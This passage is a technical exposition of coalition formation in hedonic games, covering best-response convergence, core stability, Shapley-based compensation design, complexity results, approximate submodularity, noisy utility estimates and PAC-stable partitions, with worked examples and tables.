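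### How quickly agents settle

Total profit can become reasonably high well before the agents stop moving. The proof above also works for a partition that is not Nash stable if we add to each agent's payoff the most she could gain by moving. The sum of these possible gains is therefore at least OPT minus twice the current total profit.

Suppose the agent who can gain most always moves first. She gains at least 1/n of that sum, and under the first two rules total profit rises by at least as much. Each move therefore closes at least a fraction 2/n of the gap between current profit and OPT/2. Augustine and colleagues conclude that total profit reaches at least (1 − ε)·OPT/2 within

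⌈(n/2) · ln(1/ε)⌉

moves from any starting point. For 30 agents and ε = 0.01, this means at least 49.5% of the best total after at most 70 moves. *Best Response Sequences and Tradeoffs in Submodular Resource Allocation Games* (2024) finds something similar when a designer may choose the agents' utilities. The best guarantees after a short run of moves are relatively close to the best long-run guarantees, although optimizing for one can weaken the other.

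Pay on arrival can also bring agents to an exactly Nash stable partition in n moves, if nobody has a job at the start and each agent in turn joins the firm that pays her most. Later arrivals don't affect her pay. The other firms only grow, so by submodularity she would add no more to them than when she made her choice, and she never has a reason to move.

In the running example with two firms, suppose the agents arrive in the order D, B, A, C. D joins the first firm and receives 1. B would add 2 to D's firm but 3 to the empty one, so she joins the empty one. A would add 3 to D's firm but only 2 to B's, so she joins D. C would add 3 to B's firm but only 1 to the other, so C joins B. The resulting partition is {A,D}, {B,C}, which has the highest possible total value, 10.

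Settling may take longer if the agents already have jobs. Suppose they move only for a raise of more than 10%, and every positive pay is between 1 and 1,000. An agent's pay never falls while she stays, and each of her moves raises it by more than 10%, so she can move at most 73 times, including a possible first move from zero pay. Thirty agents therefore make at most 2,190 moves before no one can get such a raise. In general, if all n agents start with a pay of at least 1, the bound is proportional to (n/α)·log W, where α is the smallest raise that makes an agent move and W is the highest possible pay.

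This bound grows without limit as α approaches zero. Augustine and colleagues leave open whether some rule for choosing who moves next reaches an exact Nash equilibrium in a number of moves polynomial in n and log W. The difficulty is that agents may already hold jobs at the start. A planner could dismiss everyone and let them choose again one by one, which takes only n moves, but no agent would voluntarily give up a paid job to allow this.

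### Letting a planner set the rewards

In *Computing Stable Coalitions*, a planner assigns agents to a fixed list of projects and also chooses their rewards p_i, which must add up to the total profit. A group T that moves to project k joins the agents Q_k who already work there and cannot push them out. A solution is core stable if no such move would create more profit than the people involved already receive:

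Σ p_i ≥ v_k(Q_k ∪ T), summed over the agents i in Q_k ∪ T, for every project k and every group T.

For submodular profits, a simple greedy method finds an exactly core stable solution with at least half of the best total profit. At each step it picks the agent and project with the largest marginal contribution, assigns the agent to the project and sets her reward equal to that contribution. Agent i's reward is therefore at least what she would have added to project k at that step and, by submodularity, at least what she would add to the final team Q_k. Submodularity also implies that the members of T together could add no more to Q_k than the sum of their rewards. The members of Q_k receive v_k(Q_k) in total, and adding the two amounts gives the condition above.

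This reasoning requires only that each project pays out its whole profit and that no agent would add more to another project than she receives now. Every Nash stable partition under pay on arrival or Shapley pay meets both conditions, so it is also core stable in this sense. The agents can reach a core stable solution by themselves in n moves, arriving in any order.

A planner can do better by tolerating a small amount of instability. For submodular profits, *Computing Stable Coalitions* gives a polynomial-time method that uses only value queries and achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the best total profit. For any fixed ε > 0, no group's move can then create more than 1 + ε times what the people involved already receive. The planner could therefore make the solution exactly stable by using outside money to multiply every reward by 1 + ε.

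When profits are subadditive, a core stable solution may not exist. Suppose there are four agents and two projects. Project 1 earns 4 if all four work on it and 2 if fewer do. Project 2 earns 1.1 with any number of agents. If everyone works on project 1, someone receives at most 1 and could earn 1.1 alone on project 2. If anyone works on project 2, the total is at most 3.1, so each agent could receive more if all four worked on project 1 and shared the 4. Project 1 is not submodular, because a fourth member adds 2 while a second adds nothing.

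For subadditive profits in general, the paper's method, which relies on demand queries, guarantees a quarter of the best total profit, and no move can create more than four times what the agents involved receive. If profit depends only on how many agents work on a project, both factors improve from four to two. Everyone on the same project can then receive the same reward, so a planner can restore equal pay with a limited loss of profit and stability.

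The same problem appears in auctions where projects are the buyers and agents are the items for sale. Each buyer bids on every item separately, and the highest bidder wins the item and pays the second-highest bid. A core stable solution corresponds to a Nash equilibrium in which the winner of each agent bids that agent's reward and every other buyer bids zero for her.

### When taking part is costly

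So far the agents have been willing to work for any positive pay. In *Compensation Design*, Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2026) study agents who can stay out and who each have a private cost c_i of taking part. A platform has a fixed budget B to attract valuable contributions, for example from video creators. The set S of agents who take part has value v(S), where v is monotone and submodular, and each participant's pay depends on S but not on anyone's cost.

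A natural rule divides the budget B in proportion to Shapley values, so agent i receives B·φ_i(S)/v(S), where φ_i(S) is her Shapley value in S. For example, the startup Parallel has an Index that pays publishers and other creators based on estimated Shapley values when AI agents use their work. But under this rule, there may be no stable outcome.

Their counterexample has four agents. At one setting of its parameters, we can write it as a table of 78 skills. Of these, 18 belong only to agent 1 and 12 only to agent 3. Agents 1 and 2 share 2 skills, agents 2 and 3 share 5, agents 2 and 4 share 10, and agents 3 and 4 share 31. The budget is 60, and agents 1 to 4 cost 15, 10, 12 and 20, respectively.

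Agent 3 always wants to take part. She would receive at least 23, well above her cost of 12. The others can keep changing their minds in a cycle:

| Taking part | Next change | Her pay if she takes part | Her cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,3} | Agent 2 joins | 10.4 | 10 |
| {1,2,3} | Agent 1 leaves | 14.6 | 15 |
| {2,3} | Agent 4 joins | 20.5 | 20 |
| {2,3,4} | Agent 2 leaves | 9.5 | 10 |
| {3,4} | Agent 1 joins | 15.4 | 15 |
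| {1,3,4} | Agent 4 leaves | 19.6 | 20 |

The last change leads back to {1,3}. The only other sets that include agent 3 are {3}, which agent 1 would join, and the set of all four, which she would leave. So no possible outcome is a Nash equilibrium.

Shapley pay fails here because the budget is fixed, which makes each agent's pay depend on the total value as well as on her own Shapley value. Agents 1 and 4 have no skills in common, yet when agent 4 joins {1,3}, agent 1's pay drops from 17.6 to 15.4 because the same budget now covers more skills. The costs don't cause the failure, since if each participant received φ_i(S) itself, subtracting everyone's costs from the earlier potential would give a potential for the new game.

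Dividing the budget by current contributions avoids the problem. Agent i receives

B · [v(S) − v(S \ {i})] / v(S),

and the platform keeps whatever is left. If she is outside S, joining pays more than it costs exactly when (1 − c_i/B)·v(S ∪ {i}) > v(S). As long as every cost is below the budget and v(S) is positive, every profitable decision to join or leave therefore raises the potential

v(S) · Π (1 − c_i/B), where the product is over the agents i in S.

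The proof needs only a small extra argument for sets with no value, so a Nash equilibrium always exists. In the four-agent example, {1,3}, with a value of 68, and {2,3}, with a value of 60, are both equilibria. The four agents cost 57 in total, so an informed planner could cover their costs and obtain the full value of 78.

Let λ be the largest cost of any agent as a share of the budget. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that every equilibrium under this rule achieves at least (1 − λ)/(2 − λ) of the best value that a planner who knew all the costs could achieve within the budget. If no agent's cost exceeds a tenth of the budget, this is at least 47%. The proof resembles the one for firms. Each agent who stays out would add little value relative to her cost, and by submodularity, the agents in the best set who stay out would together add at most the sum of these small amounts.

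No fixed payment rule that ignores costs can guarantee more than half of the optimal value. An example shows this for rules that treat equal contributors equally. Suppose 2k agents each contribute 1, where half have no cost and the other half each have a cost slightly above B/(k + 1). The platform could afford all of them. But once the k agents with no cost take part, an additional agent would receive at most B/(k + 1), which is less than its cost, so the other half stay out.

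Equilibria exist but can be hard to reach. Finding one under the current-contribution rule is PLS-complete, and agents who keep making profitable changes may need exponentially many steps. Standard learning algorithms can instead approach a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a probability distribution over outcomes in which no agent would gain on average by committing in advance to joining or staying out. These algorithms don't need to know the other agents' costs. Under either rule, when every cost is tiny compared with the budget, the average value of such an equilibrium is at least close to half of the best possible. Shapley pay can therefore still work reasonably well on average, even if agents never stop joining and leaving.

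These guarantees depend on v being both monotone and submodular. If v is submodular but not monotone and some costs are zero, agents who lower the team's value may take part even without pay, and no payment rule can guarantee any fixed share of the best value. If v is monotone but only fractionally subadditive, a rule designed with polynomially many value queries cannot guarantee much more than 1/√n of the best value across all coarse correlated equilibria.

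## What happens when members of the same team value it differently?

With a shared utility, some partition is always both core stable and individually stable, and if the utility is monotone, that partition is also Nash stable. If members of the same team value it differently, all of these guarantees can fail, even when every agent's utility is monotone and submodular.

Suppose three agents can form teams of at most two, and each agent's utility is the sum of the values she places on her teammates. Agent 1 values agent 2 at 2 and agent 3 at 1. Agent 2 values agent 3 at 2 and agent 1 at 1. Agent 3 values agent 1 at 2 and agent 2 at 1. Being alone is worth 0. These utilities are additive, so they are monotone and submodular.

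| Partition | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Who gains by moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2}, {3} | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 joins 3 |
| {2,3}, {1} | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 joins 1 |
| {1,3}, {2} | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 joins 2 |
| {1}, {2}, {3} | 0 | 0 | 0 | anyone joins anyone |

In each case, the agent who receives the newcomer also gains. So no partition is core stable, Nash stable or individually stable, and the agents can cycle through the first three partitions forever. Without the cap, all three agents would form one team and get 3 each.

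The sorted list of utilities from the earlier existence proof does not rise here. It is (2,1,0) in all three partitions with a pair.

The earlier results don't require teammates to receive equal amounts. If each agent received U(C) multiplied by her own positive constant, all agents would still rank teams in the same order, so the stable partitions would stay the same. Under the previous section's rules for firms, pay also differs between teammates because it depends on their contributions, but those rules have a potential, which rules out a cycle of profitable moves. The three agents here have neither a common ranking nor a potential.

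The game becomes less stable as the agents disagree more strongly. Suppose each agent values her favourite at M > 1 and the other agent at 1. In {1,2}, {3}, agent 2 could raise her utility from 1 to M by pairing with agent 3, who is alone and would lose nothing. The partition is therefore 1/M-approximately core stable, and no other partition does better. If M is 1.01, the agents stay where they are as long as they ignore gains of up to 1%, but if M is 100, no partition achieves a factor above 0.01. With a shared monotone submodular utility, the greedy method always achieves a factor of at least 0.632.

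Contractual individual stability survives. In {1,2}, {3}, agent 1 would veto agent 2's departure, and agent 3 cannot join a full pair.

### A ring of any size

Nash stability can fail for larger caps too. Bullinger and colleagues use a ring of n agents in which each agent values the next agent at 1 and everyone else at 0. They study it with a minimum team size, but the argument is shorter with only a cap κ below n.

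If κ does not divide n, some team T has room. Since T does not include everyone, some agent outside T comes just before a member of T on the ring. She has utility 0 now and would get 1 by joining T, so the partition is not Nash stable. If κ divides n, any partition into full teams is Nash stable, as before.

But every partition of this ring is core stable, because any team of at most κ agents has a member whose successor is missing. She would get 0 from the team, so she has no reason to help form it.

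### Adding up values for teammates

In an additively separable hedonic game, each agent values a team by adding up her values for her teammates. Bogomolnaia and Jackson introduced these games in 2002. A game with n agents can be described with n(n − 1) numbers. Most of the literature allows negative values, which an agent assigns to people she would rather avoid.

*Stable partitions in additively separable hedonic games* (Aziz, Brandt and Seedig, 2010) reports Sung and Dimitrov's proof that, with negative values, it is NP-hard to tell whether a core stable, Nash stable or individually stable partition exists. Bullinger and colleagues proved that the problem remains hard for Nash stability when coalition size is capped, for every cap of at least 2. But their proof gives most pairs of agents a value so negative that one bad teammate outweighs all the good ones. Such utilities are not monotone,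 so the proof does not cover games in which adding a teammate never does harm.

Suppose values are mutual, so i values j as much as j values i. A Nash stable partition then always exists, with or without a cap. If an agent moves and gains Δ, her old teammates together lose what she got from them, and her new teammates together gain what she now gets from them. Social welfare therefore rises by 2Δ, so a partition with the highest social welfare is Nash stable.

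Finding a Nash stable partition can still be hard. Gairing and Savani (2015), in *Computing stable outcomes in symmetric additively-separable hedonic games*, prove that the problem is PLS-complete, and that it stays so if each member of a team can veto newcomers. They start from a game in which every player joins one of two parties and wants to be with the players she values. Turning it into a hedonic game requires stopping the players from forming a third group. One way is to add two leaders who each share a very high mutual value with every original player, but who dislike each other enough to outweigh all those values combined. In a stable partition, the leaders are then in different groups and every original player is with one of them.

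The proof again depends on negative values. If no values are negative and team size is not capped, everyone can join one team. If values are nonnegative but team size is capped at κ, the problem is still easy in two cases. When κ divides n, full teams are stable. When κ = 2, both members of a pair get the same utility, so the results for a shared monotone utility apply. The PLS result does not settle the other cases.

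### When a cap empties the core

Mutual values do not guarantee a core stable partition. Aziz, Brandt and Seedig describe a game with no such partition, in which six agents form a ring and neighbours value each other alternately at 6 and 5, starting with 6 for agents 1 and 2. Agents 1, 3 and 5 also value one another at 4. All other pairs have a value of −33, which keeps them apart. Their proof that deciding whether a core stable partition exists is NP-hard, even with mutual values, uses copies of this game.

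Replacing −33 with 0 and capping teams at three agents would not preserve the example, because the partition {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} would then be core stable. Agents 2 and 5 would each have 11, the most they can get from two teammates. Agent 1 would have 10 and could get at most 9 without agents 2 and 5. Of the other three, only agents 3 and 4 value each other, and agent 3 would drop from 9 to 6 by leaving with agent 4.

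Other games have an empty core even without negative values. In *Coalition Formation with Bounded Coalition Size*, Levinger, Hazon and colleagues (2024) give an example with mutual values and teams of at most three, which they verified by checking every possible partition by computer. They also prove that for every cap of at least 3, it is NP-hard to decide whether a core stable partition exists. These utilities are additive and non-negative, so they are monotone and submodular. With a shared utility and the same fixed cap, a core stable partition always exists and an algorithm can find one in polynomial time.

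For teams of three, the proof starts from a problem in which people want roommates who are close to them in some space. Two people at distance d value each other at 2M − d, where M is one more than the largest distance. Every value then lies between M + 1 and 2M, so two roommates are always worth more than one, and each person prefers the group of three with the smallest total distance to her. For a larger cap κ, the proof adds groups of κ − 3 extra agents to fill the remaining places.

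The problem is easier when all mutual values are 0 or 1, so each agent wants as many friends as possible on her team. For κ = 3, Levinger and colleagues find a core stable partition by starting with everyone alone and letting blocking coalitions form. Once three mutual friends form a team, each has the maximum utility of 2, so the algorithm never moves them again. Any other blocking coalition raises the total utility by at least 2, so the process ends in polynomial time.

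For κ above 3, they do not know whether a core stable partition always exists. For κ = 5, they ran a simple search on more than 100 million random graphs, and it found such a partition every time.

### Minimum sizes and fixed numbers of teams

Other rules about team size can remove even the weakest forms of stability. In the earlier example, hiking groups must have four to seven people, so eight hikers have to form two groups of four. Suppose one hiker is a guide, who has a mutual value of 1 with each of the others, and the others don't care about one another. Anyone in the group without the guide would gain by joining her, and nobody in either group would lose. If hikers may leave even when their old group becomes too small, no partition is contractually individually stable.

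Bullinger and colleagues use this kind of example, with 2λ agents, for every minimum λ of at least 2 and every larger maximum μ. But if μ is at least 2λ, all the agents can form a single team, which is stable. Using μ + 1 agents in those cases repairs the proof. The guide's team then has room, because at least λ agents must be in other teams. If agents may leave a team only when enough members remain, a contractually individually stable partition exists whenever some partition meets the size limits.

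Fioravantes, Gahlawat and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Rationality in Constrained Hedonic Games*, require only that there be exactly k teams and that nobody would rather be alone. Deciding whether such a partition exists is NP-complete for every k ≥ 2, even with mutual values. The problem is trivial if the only constraint is a cap on team size, because everyone can be alone. It is also trivial if no value is negative, because being alone is then never better.

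### What makes stability hard to decide

Peters and Elkind (2015), in *Simple Causes of Complexity in Hedonic Games*, look for a common reason why so many classes of hedonic game are hard. They divide the other agents into an agent's friends, whom she likes at least as much as being alone, and her enemies. Deciding whether a core stable partition exists is NP-hard if a class of games can express the following preferences for every pattern of mutual friendships with at most three friends each:

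- An agent can rank pairs with her friends in any order, including ties.
- A team with enemies and no friends is no better than being alone.
- A team with one friend and at least one enemy, or two friends and at least two enemies, is worse than a pair with any friend.

The proof turns each clause of a logical formula into a ring of nine agents, each of whom prefers the next agent to the previous one. As with the three agents at the start of this section, the number of agents is odd, so if they pair only with each other, at least one is left without a partner, and the agent before her wants to switch to her. The ring is stable only if one of its members pairs with an outside agent who stands for a true part of the clause.

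Monotone submodular utilities meet these conditions when κ = 2. We can give each friend a positive value in the required order and each enemy a value of 0. Teams of three or more cannot form, so the third condition holds. It is therefore NP-hard to decide whether a core stable partition into teams of at most two exists, even though there are fewer than n² possible teams.

When κ is 3 or more, the third condition conflicts with monotonicity, which requires an agent with one friend and one enemy on her team to be at least as well off as with the friend alone. This conflict does not depend on submodularity. The hardness result for larger caps comes instead from Levinger and colleagues' proof, which does not require anyone to dislike a teammate.

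A game can also meet the third condition without negative values. In fractional hedonic games, an agent's utility is the average of her values for the team's members, counting 0 for herself. Adding a teammate worth 0 lowers a positive average, so the utility is not monotone and the conflict does not apply. Peters and Elkind prove that the core is hard to decide in these games even when no value is negative.

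For Nash stability, they need stronger conditions, among them that an agent strictly prefers being alone to being with only enemies. No monotone utility satisfies this, whatever the cap. For pairs, the problem is in fact easy:

1. If n is even, divide the agents into pairs in any way. The result is Nash stable because every team is full.
2. If n is odd, try each agent ℓ in turn as the one left alone. Draw an edge between two other agents if neither would rather be with ℓ than with the other.
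3. Check whether these edges allow all agents except ℓ to pair up. If they do for some ℓ, the result is Nash stable. If they never do, no Nash stable partition exists.

It is enough to check partitions with only one lone agent. If a Nash stable partition has several lone agents, none of them gains by joining another, so pairing two of them keeps the partition Nash stable. Each check is a matching problem solvable in polynomial time, and at most n checks are needed. In the three-agent game, all three checks fail.

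The next table shows what is known for additive utilities with a size cap and no negative values.

| Values | Size cap | Core stable partition | Nash stable partition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual | 2 | always exists | always exists |
| Mutual | 3 or more | NP-hard to decide | always exists |
| Any | 2 | NP-hard to decide | polynomial time to decide |
| Any | 3 or more | NP-hard to decide | may not exist |

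### Judging a team by its best member

Some agents may care only about their favourite teammate, such as a student who wants to work with one particular expert. Agent i's utility is then

u_i(C) = max { v_i(j) : j in C, j ≠ i },

or 0 if she is alone. With non-negative values, this is monotone and submodular for the same reason as a single skill in an expertise game. *Hedonic Expertise Games* names best-member games as the existing class closest to its own. The difference is that in an expertise game everyone agrees on how good each agent is at a skill, whereas here each agent has her own ranking of the others.

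*Individual-based stability in hedonic games depending on the best or worst players* (Aziz, Harrenstein and Pyrga, 2011) studies these games without a size cap. If nobody minds extra teammates, a single team of everyone is perfect. The standard definition avoids this by having agents prefer the smaller of two teams whose best members they like equally. This tie-break makes the preferences non-monotone, because a newcomer who is nobody's favourite makes the team worse.

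If no agent is ever indifferent between two others, a strictly core stable partition exists, and a method called top trading cycles finds one. Each agent points to her favourite among the remaining agents, or to herself if she would rather be alone. Following the pointers eventually leads to a cycle. The agents on the cycle form a team and leave, and the others repeat the process.

Suppose a coalition weakly blocks the partition and includes a member of the first team. She already has her favourite, so the coalition must include that favourite or she would be worse off. The same is true of the favourite's favourite, and so on round the cycle, so the coalition contains the whole first team. If it contained anyone else, it would be larger and she would be worse off. It must therefore be the first team itself, in which case nobody gains. The same reasoning applies to each later team.

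This method doesn't work with ties, because an agent with two favourites can point to either, and the choice affects who is left for the others. Aziz and colleagues cite a proof by Cechlárová and Hajduková that with ties it is NP-hard to decide whether a core stable partition exists. An individually stable partition always exists, even with ties, and Aziz and colleagues find one in linear time. A Nash stable partition may not exist. When there are no ties, Aziz and colleagues can decide in linear time whether one does, but they leave the case with ties open.

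With a size cap, even strict preferences do not guarantee a core stable partition. When teams have at most two members, an agent's best teammate is her only teammate, so the three-agent game is also a best-member game. In that game, agent 1 points to 2, 2 points to 3, and 3 points back to 1, and this cycle is too long to form a team. Strict preferences still make the problem easier. For pairs, Irving's 1985 algorithm runs in polynomial time and either finds a core stable partition or shows that none exists, whereas by Peters and Elkind's result the problem is NP-hard when ties are possible.

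Aziz and colleagues also consider a version in which a single unacceptable teammate makes a team worse than being alone, however good its best member is. In this version, deciding whether a Nash stable or an individually stable partition exists is NP-complete, even with strict preferences. They identify one person's power to spoil a team as a key source of hardness, and monotonicity rules out that power.

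### Skills that complete tasks

Unlike in an expertise game, where every skill has a value by itself, skills in a hedonic skill game are useful only for completing tasks. Each agent has a set of skills, and each task has a weight and requires a set of skills. A team can complete a task if its members together have all the required skills, and an agent's utility depends on the tasks her team can complete.

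If every task requires one skill, the total weight of the tasks a team can complete is a weighted coverage function, just as in an expertise game. If a task requires two skills, the total may not be submodular, because an agent with the second skill adds nothing by herself but completes the task when she joins someone with the first. The total is monotone in both cases, so if every member received the full total, the utility would be shared and monotone, and a Nash stable partition would always exist.

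Yet deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, as Gourvès and Monaco report in *Nash Stability in Hedonic Skill Games*. The difficulty must therefore come from how agents benefit from the tasks.

This can happen, for example, when each completed task's weight is split equally among the teammates who have any of the skills it requires. Suppose one task requires skill x and has weight 2, and another requires x and y and has weight 4. Agent 1 has both skills and agent 2 has only y. Alone, agent 1 gets 6 and agent 2 gets 0. Together, agent 1 gets 2 + 2 = 4 and agent 2 gets 2. Agent 2 therefore wants to join agent 1, who then wants to leave, as in the stalker game.

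Gourvès and Monaco also characterize which games have a Nash stable partition, based on whether each agent has one skill or several and whether each task requires one skill or several. In the journal version, they determine how hard it is to compute a stable partition in these cases and whether agents who keep moving reach one from every starting point. They also analyse the price of anarchy for the cases in which a stable partition always exists.

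## What survives when the joint utility is estimated or only roughly submodular?

Planners rarely know a joint utility exactly, and some people achieve far more together than their separate contributions suggest. Stable partitions still exist in both cases, because the earlier existence proof for monotone shared utilities does not use submodularity. However, it is difficult to find a stable partition, or one close to it.

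### Measuring how far a utility is from submodular

Das and Kempe (2011), in *Submodular meets Spectral*, studied how to choose variables for a regression, where two variables can predict much more together than separately. They introduced the submodularity ratio, which compares what agents add one at a time with what they add as a group. For teams of at most κ agents, it is

γ = min over L and S of Σ_{i in S} [U(L ∪ {i}) − U(L)] / [U(L ∪ S) − U(L)],

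where L and S have no members in common, L has fewer than κ agents, S has between 1 and κ, and 0/0 counts as 1. If U is submodular, γ is 1. If γ is 0.5, a group may add up to twice as much as its members' separate contributions suggest. If two agents are worthless apart but valuable together, γ is 0.

Only one step in the proof of the greedy guarantee changes. The members of a best team C* now add at most 1/γ times the sum of their separate contributions, so each new agent closes at least a fraction γ/κ of the gap to the best team. After κ agents, the greedy team G satisfies

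U(G) ≥ [1 − (1 − γ/κ)^κ] · U(C*) ≥ (1 − e^(−γ)) · U(C*).

Das and Kempe proved this factor for regression, and *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) uses their later version for monotone functions in general.

We build a stable partition by repeating the greedy method on the agents who remain, so the factor must hold for them too. It does, because removing agents only removes pairs L and S from the minimum that defines γ, so γ cannot fall. By the earlier lemma, the result is a (1 − e^(−γ))-approximately core stable partition. The factor is about 0.55 for γ = 0.8 and 0.39 for γ = 0.5.

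In the running example with κ = 2, suppose again that a team covering k skills is worth 2^k − 1. B and C are worth 7 each alone but 63 together, which gives the lowest ratio, γ = 14/63 ≈ 0.22. The guarantee for pairs is then 0.21, while the greedy team {A,B} achieves 0.49. Once A and B have left, the ratio for C and D is 8/15 ≈ 0.53.

Accounting for curvature can improve the factor. The curvature α is the largest share of an agent's marginal contribution that can disappear as her team grows. *The Approximation Ratio for the Risk of Myopic Bayesian Active Learning* (2026) cites a result by Bian and colleagues that the greedy method achieves (1 − e^(−αγ))/α, which is about 0.66 for γ = 0.8 and α = 0.5. Removing agents cannot raise α either, so this factor also carries over to partitions.

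Computing γ exactly may require checking very many groups. But *Approximate Submodular Functions and Performance Guarantees* (2018) shows, in an equivalent form, that γ is at least (1 − δ)/(1 + δ) if every marginal contribution is within a factor 1 ± δ of its value under some submodular utility. For δ = 0.1, γ is at least about 0.82 and the greedy factor is at least 0.55.

A utility can be close to submodular on every team and still have γ = 0, which makes the guarantee worthless. Suppose κ = 3, every team of one or two agents is worth 100, and every team of three is worth 101. These values are within 1% of a submodular utility, but γ is 0 because adding either of two agents to a one-agent team adds nothing, while adding both adds 1. The greedy method still always finds a best team in this example.

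### Stable for the estimates, nearly stable in fact

Now suppose we have an estimate Û(C) for every allowed team C, with

(1 − δ)·U(C) ≤ Û(C) ≤ (1 + δ)·U(C).

The estimates assign one number to each team, so some partition π is core stable for them, even if the errors have destroyed both monotonicity and submodularity. For any allowed team C, some member i then has Û(π(i)) ≥ Û(C), and therefore

U(π(i)) ≥ Û(π(i))/(1 + δ) ≥ Û(C)/(1 + δ) ≥ [(1 − δ)/(1 + δ)] · U(C).

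The partition is thus (1 − δ)/(1 + δ)-approximately core stable for the true utility. With errors of up to 10%, the factor is about 0.82, so no group can raise every member's utility by more than about 22%. By the same reasoning, a partition with the highest estimated total has at least about 82% of the best true total.

In the running example with κ = 2, suppose we estimate {A,B} at 5.5, which is 10% too high, {B,C} at 5.4, which is 10% too low, and every other team correctly. Forming the best team first then gives {A,B}, {C,D}, which is 5/6-approximately core stable under the true utilities. If every error is below 1/11, or about 9%, {B,C} still forms first.

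Nash stability is more fragile because it depends on monotonicity. Suppose agent 1 is worth 1, agent 2 is worth 3, and the pair is worth 3, but we estimate the pair at 2.9. The estimated game is then another stalker game, which has no Nash stable partition.

One way to make the estimates monotone is to replace each team's estimate with the highest estimate for any team contained in it. The new estimates stay within the same error bounds because the true utility is monotone. Since the new estimates are monotone, some partition is Nash stable under them, and in that partition no agent can raise its true utility by more than a factor of (1 + δ)/(1 − δ) by moving.

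Alternatively, agents can move only when doing so raises their estimated utility by more than that factor. Every move then improves the agent's true utility, which raises the sorted list of true utilities, so the agents must eventually stop. At that point, no agent can raise its true utility by more than the square of the factor, or about 1.49 for errors of 10%. This works even if the estimates change each time an agent checks them.

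### Why the greedy method is more sensitive to errors

For large teams, we may be unable to find a core stable partition even for the estimated utilities. The greedy method is feasible, but it compares teams that differ by one member, and a small error in a large team's value can be as large as the value a newcomer would add.

Suppose the true utility is additive and κ = 100. There are ten stars worth 2 each, many regulars worth 1 each and many helpers worth 0.001 each. The greedy method picks the stars first, which gives a value of 20. Adding a regular would raise the value to 21, but suppose our estimate is 1 too low for every team with all ten stars, exactly one regular and any number of helpers. Each error is below 5%. A helper now looks more useful than a regular at every step, so the method adds 90 helpers and reaches about 20.1 instead of the possible 110.

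*Maximization of Approximately Submodular Functions* (Horel and Singer, 2024) uses a similar example, but there the error affects only the stars with one regular and no helpers, so the greedy method would recover after adding a single helper. Extending the error to teams with helpers fixes the example.

They also prove that the greedy method keeps a constant factor if the errors are small compared with 1/κ. Applied to the true utility of the chosen team, their argument gives

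[1 − (1 − 1/κ)^κ · ((1 − δ)/(1 + δ))^κ] / [1 + 2κδ/(1 − δ)].

For a submodular utility and κ = 10, the table compares this factor with the one for a partition that is exactly core stable under the estimates.

| Largest error δ | Exactly core stable for the estimates | Greedy method on the estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.651 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 0.645 |
| 1% | 0.980 | 0.594 |
| 5% | 0.905 | 0.425 |
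| 10% | 0.818 | 0.296 |

More elaborate algorithms cannot avoid the problem in general. Horel and Singer prove that once errors are somewhat larger than 1/√n, no algorithm using polynomially many estimates can guarantee any constant share of the best team's value. They prove the same for coverage utilities, and so for expertise games, once errors are somewhat larger than 1/n^(1/3). In their proof, a hidden crew of agents is especially useful, like the secret theatre crew described earlier, but the errors can make almost every large team look ordinary. By the lemma, the same limits apply to approximate core stability.

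If returns diminish slowly, ignoring the estimates for larger teams is safer. Horel and Singer also analyse picking the κ agents with the highest estimated solo utilities. If the true utility has curvature c, each agent adds at least a fraction 1 − c of her solo utility to any team, so the chosen team's utility is at least (1 − c)(1 − δ)/(1 + δ) times that of the best team. Sorting the agents by their solo estimates and cutting the list into blocks of κ gives a partition with the same factor. In the example with stars, c is 0, and this method finds the best team.

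These limits also assume worst-case errors. *Submodular Optimization under Noise* (2016) instead studies random errors that stay the same when an algorithm repeats a query. *A Unified Approach to Submodular Maximization Under Noise* (Bhawalkar, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 1 − 1/e approximation is still achievable in this setting when maximizing a monotone submodular function under a size cap. It also gives a general way to adapt algorithms designed for exact values, provided they tolerate small errors.

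If each measurement has an independent random error, a planner can reduce the error by averaging several measurements of the same team. Halving the error takes about four times as many measurements. Since the greedy method needs errors of about 1/κ or less, the number of measurements per team grows roughly as κ².

### Learning from past teams

Predicting the value of every other coalition is hard when a planner has only records of past ones and cannot choose which to evaluate. *Curvature and Optimal Algorithms for Learning and Minimizing Submodular Functions* (2013) describes an algorithm by Balcan and Harvey that learns any non-negative monotone submodular function to within a factor of √(n + 1) on most coalitions drawn from the same distribution as the examples. In *Submodular Functions* (2010), Balcan and Harvey prove that polynomially many examples cannot in general give a factor much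 better than n^(1/3).

This limit holds even for matroid rank functions, for which the greedy method finds a best team with few value queries. Finding a good team can therefore be much easier than learning what every team is worth. Learning is easier if each agent appears in the sampled coalitions independently of the others. *Representation, Approximation and Learning of Submodular Functions Using Low-rank Decision Trees* (2013) reports that some submodular functions can then be learned to within a constant factor on all but a small fixed share of coalitions.

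But random examples may not be enough to find a good team. *The Limitations of Optimization from Samples* (2015) proves that for coverage functions, no algorithm can find a team within a constant factor of the best, whatever distribution the examples are drawn from. This does not by itself rule out finding approximately core stable partitions, since a partition could contain a nearly best team without the planner knowing which one it is.

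A more modest aim is a partition that is probably stable. *Forming Probably Stable Communities with Limited Interactions* (2018) calls a partition ε-PAC stable if a coalition drawn at random from a given distribution blocks it with probability below ε. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a standard framework in learning theory. *PAC learning and stabilizing Hedonic Games* (2023) describes this kind of stability as seemingly very hard to achieve for hedonic games, but a shared utility makes it easy:

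1. Ignore sampled coalitions above the size cap.
2. Form the sampled coalition with the highest utility among those whose members are all free.
3. Repeat until no sampled coalition has all its members free, and leave the remaining agents alone.

No sampled coalition can block the result, for the same reason that no coalition can block the result of the original greedy procedure.

We can calculate how many samples are enough. If a partition is blocked with probability at least ε, the chance that none of m independent samples blocks it is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). Adding up this chance over all partitions shows that

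m ≥ [ln(number of partitions) + ln(1/q)] / ε

samples suffice, where q is the acceptable probability of failure. Thirty agents have about 8.5 × 10^23 partitions, so for ε = 0.05 and q = 0.01, about 1,200 samples are enough. The list of all coalitions of up to ten agents has 53 million entries.

The logarithm in this bound grows slightly faster than n. *A Learning Framework for Distribution-Based Game-Theoretic Solution Concepts* (Jha and Zick, 2019) proves that a number of samples proportional to n is enough for any class of hedonic games in which some algorithm always finds a partition that no sampled coalition blocks.

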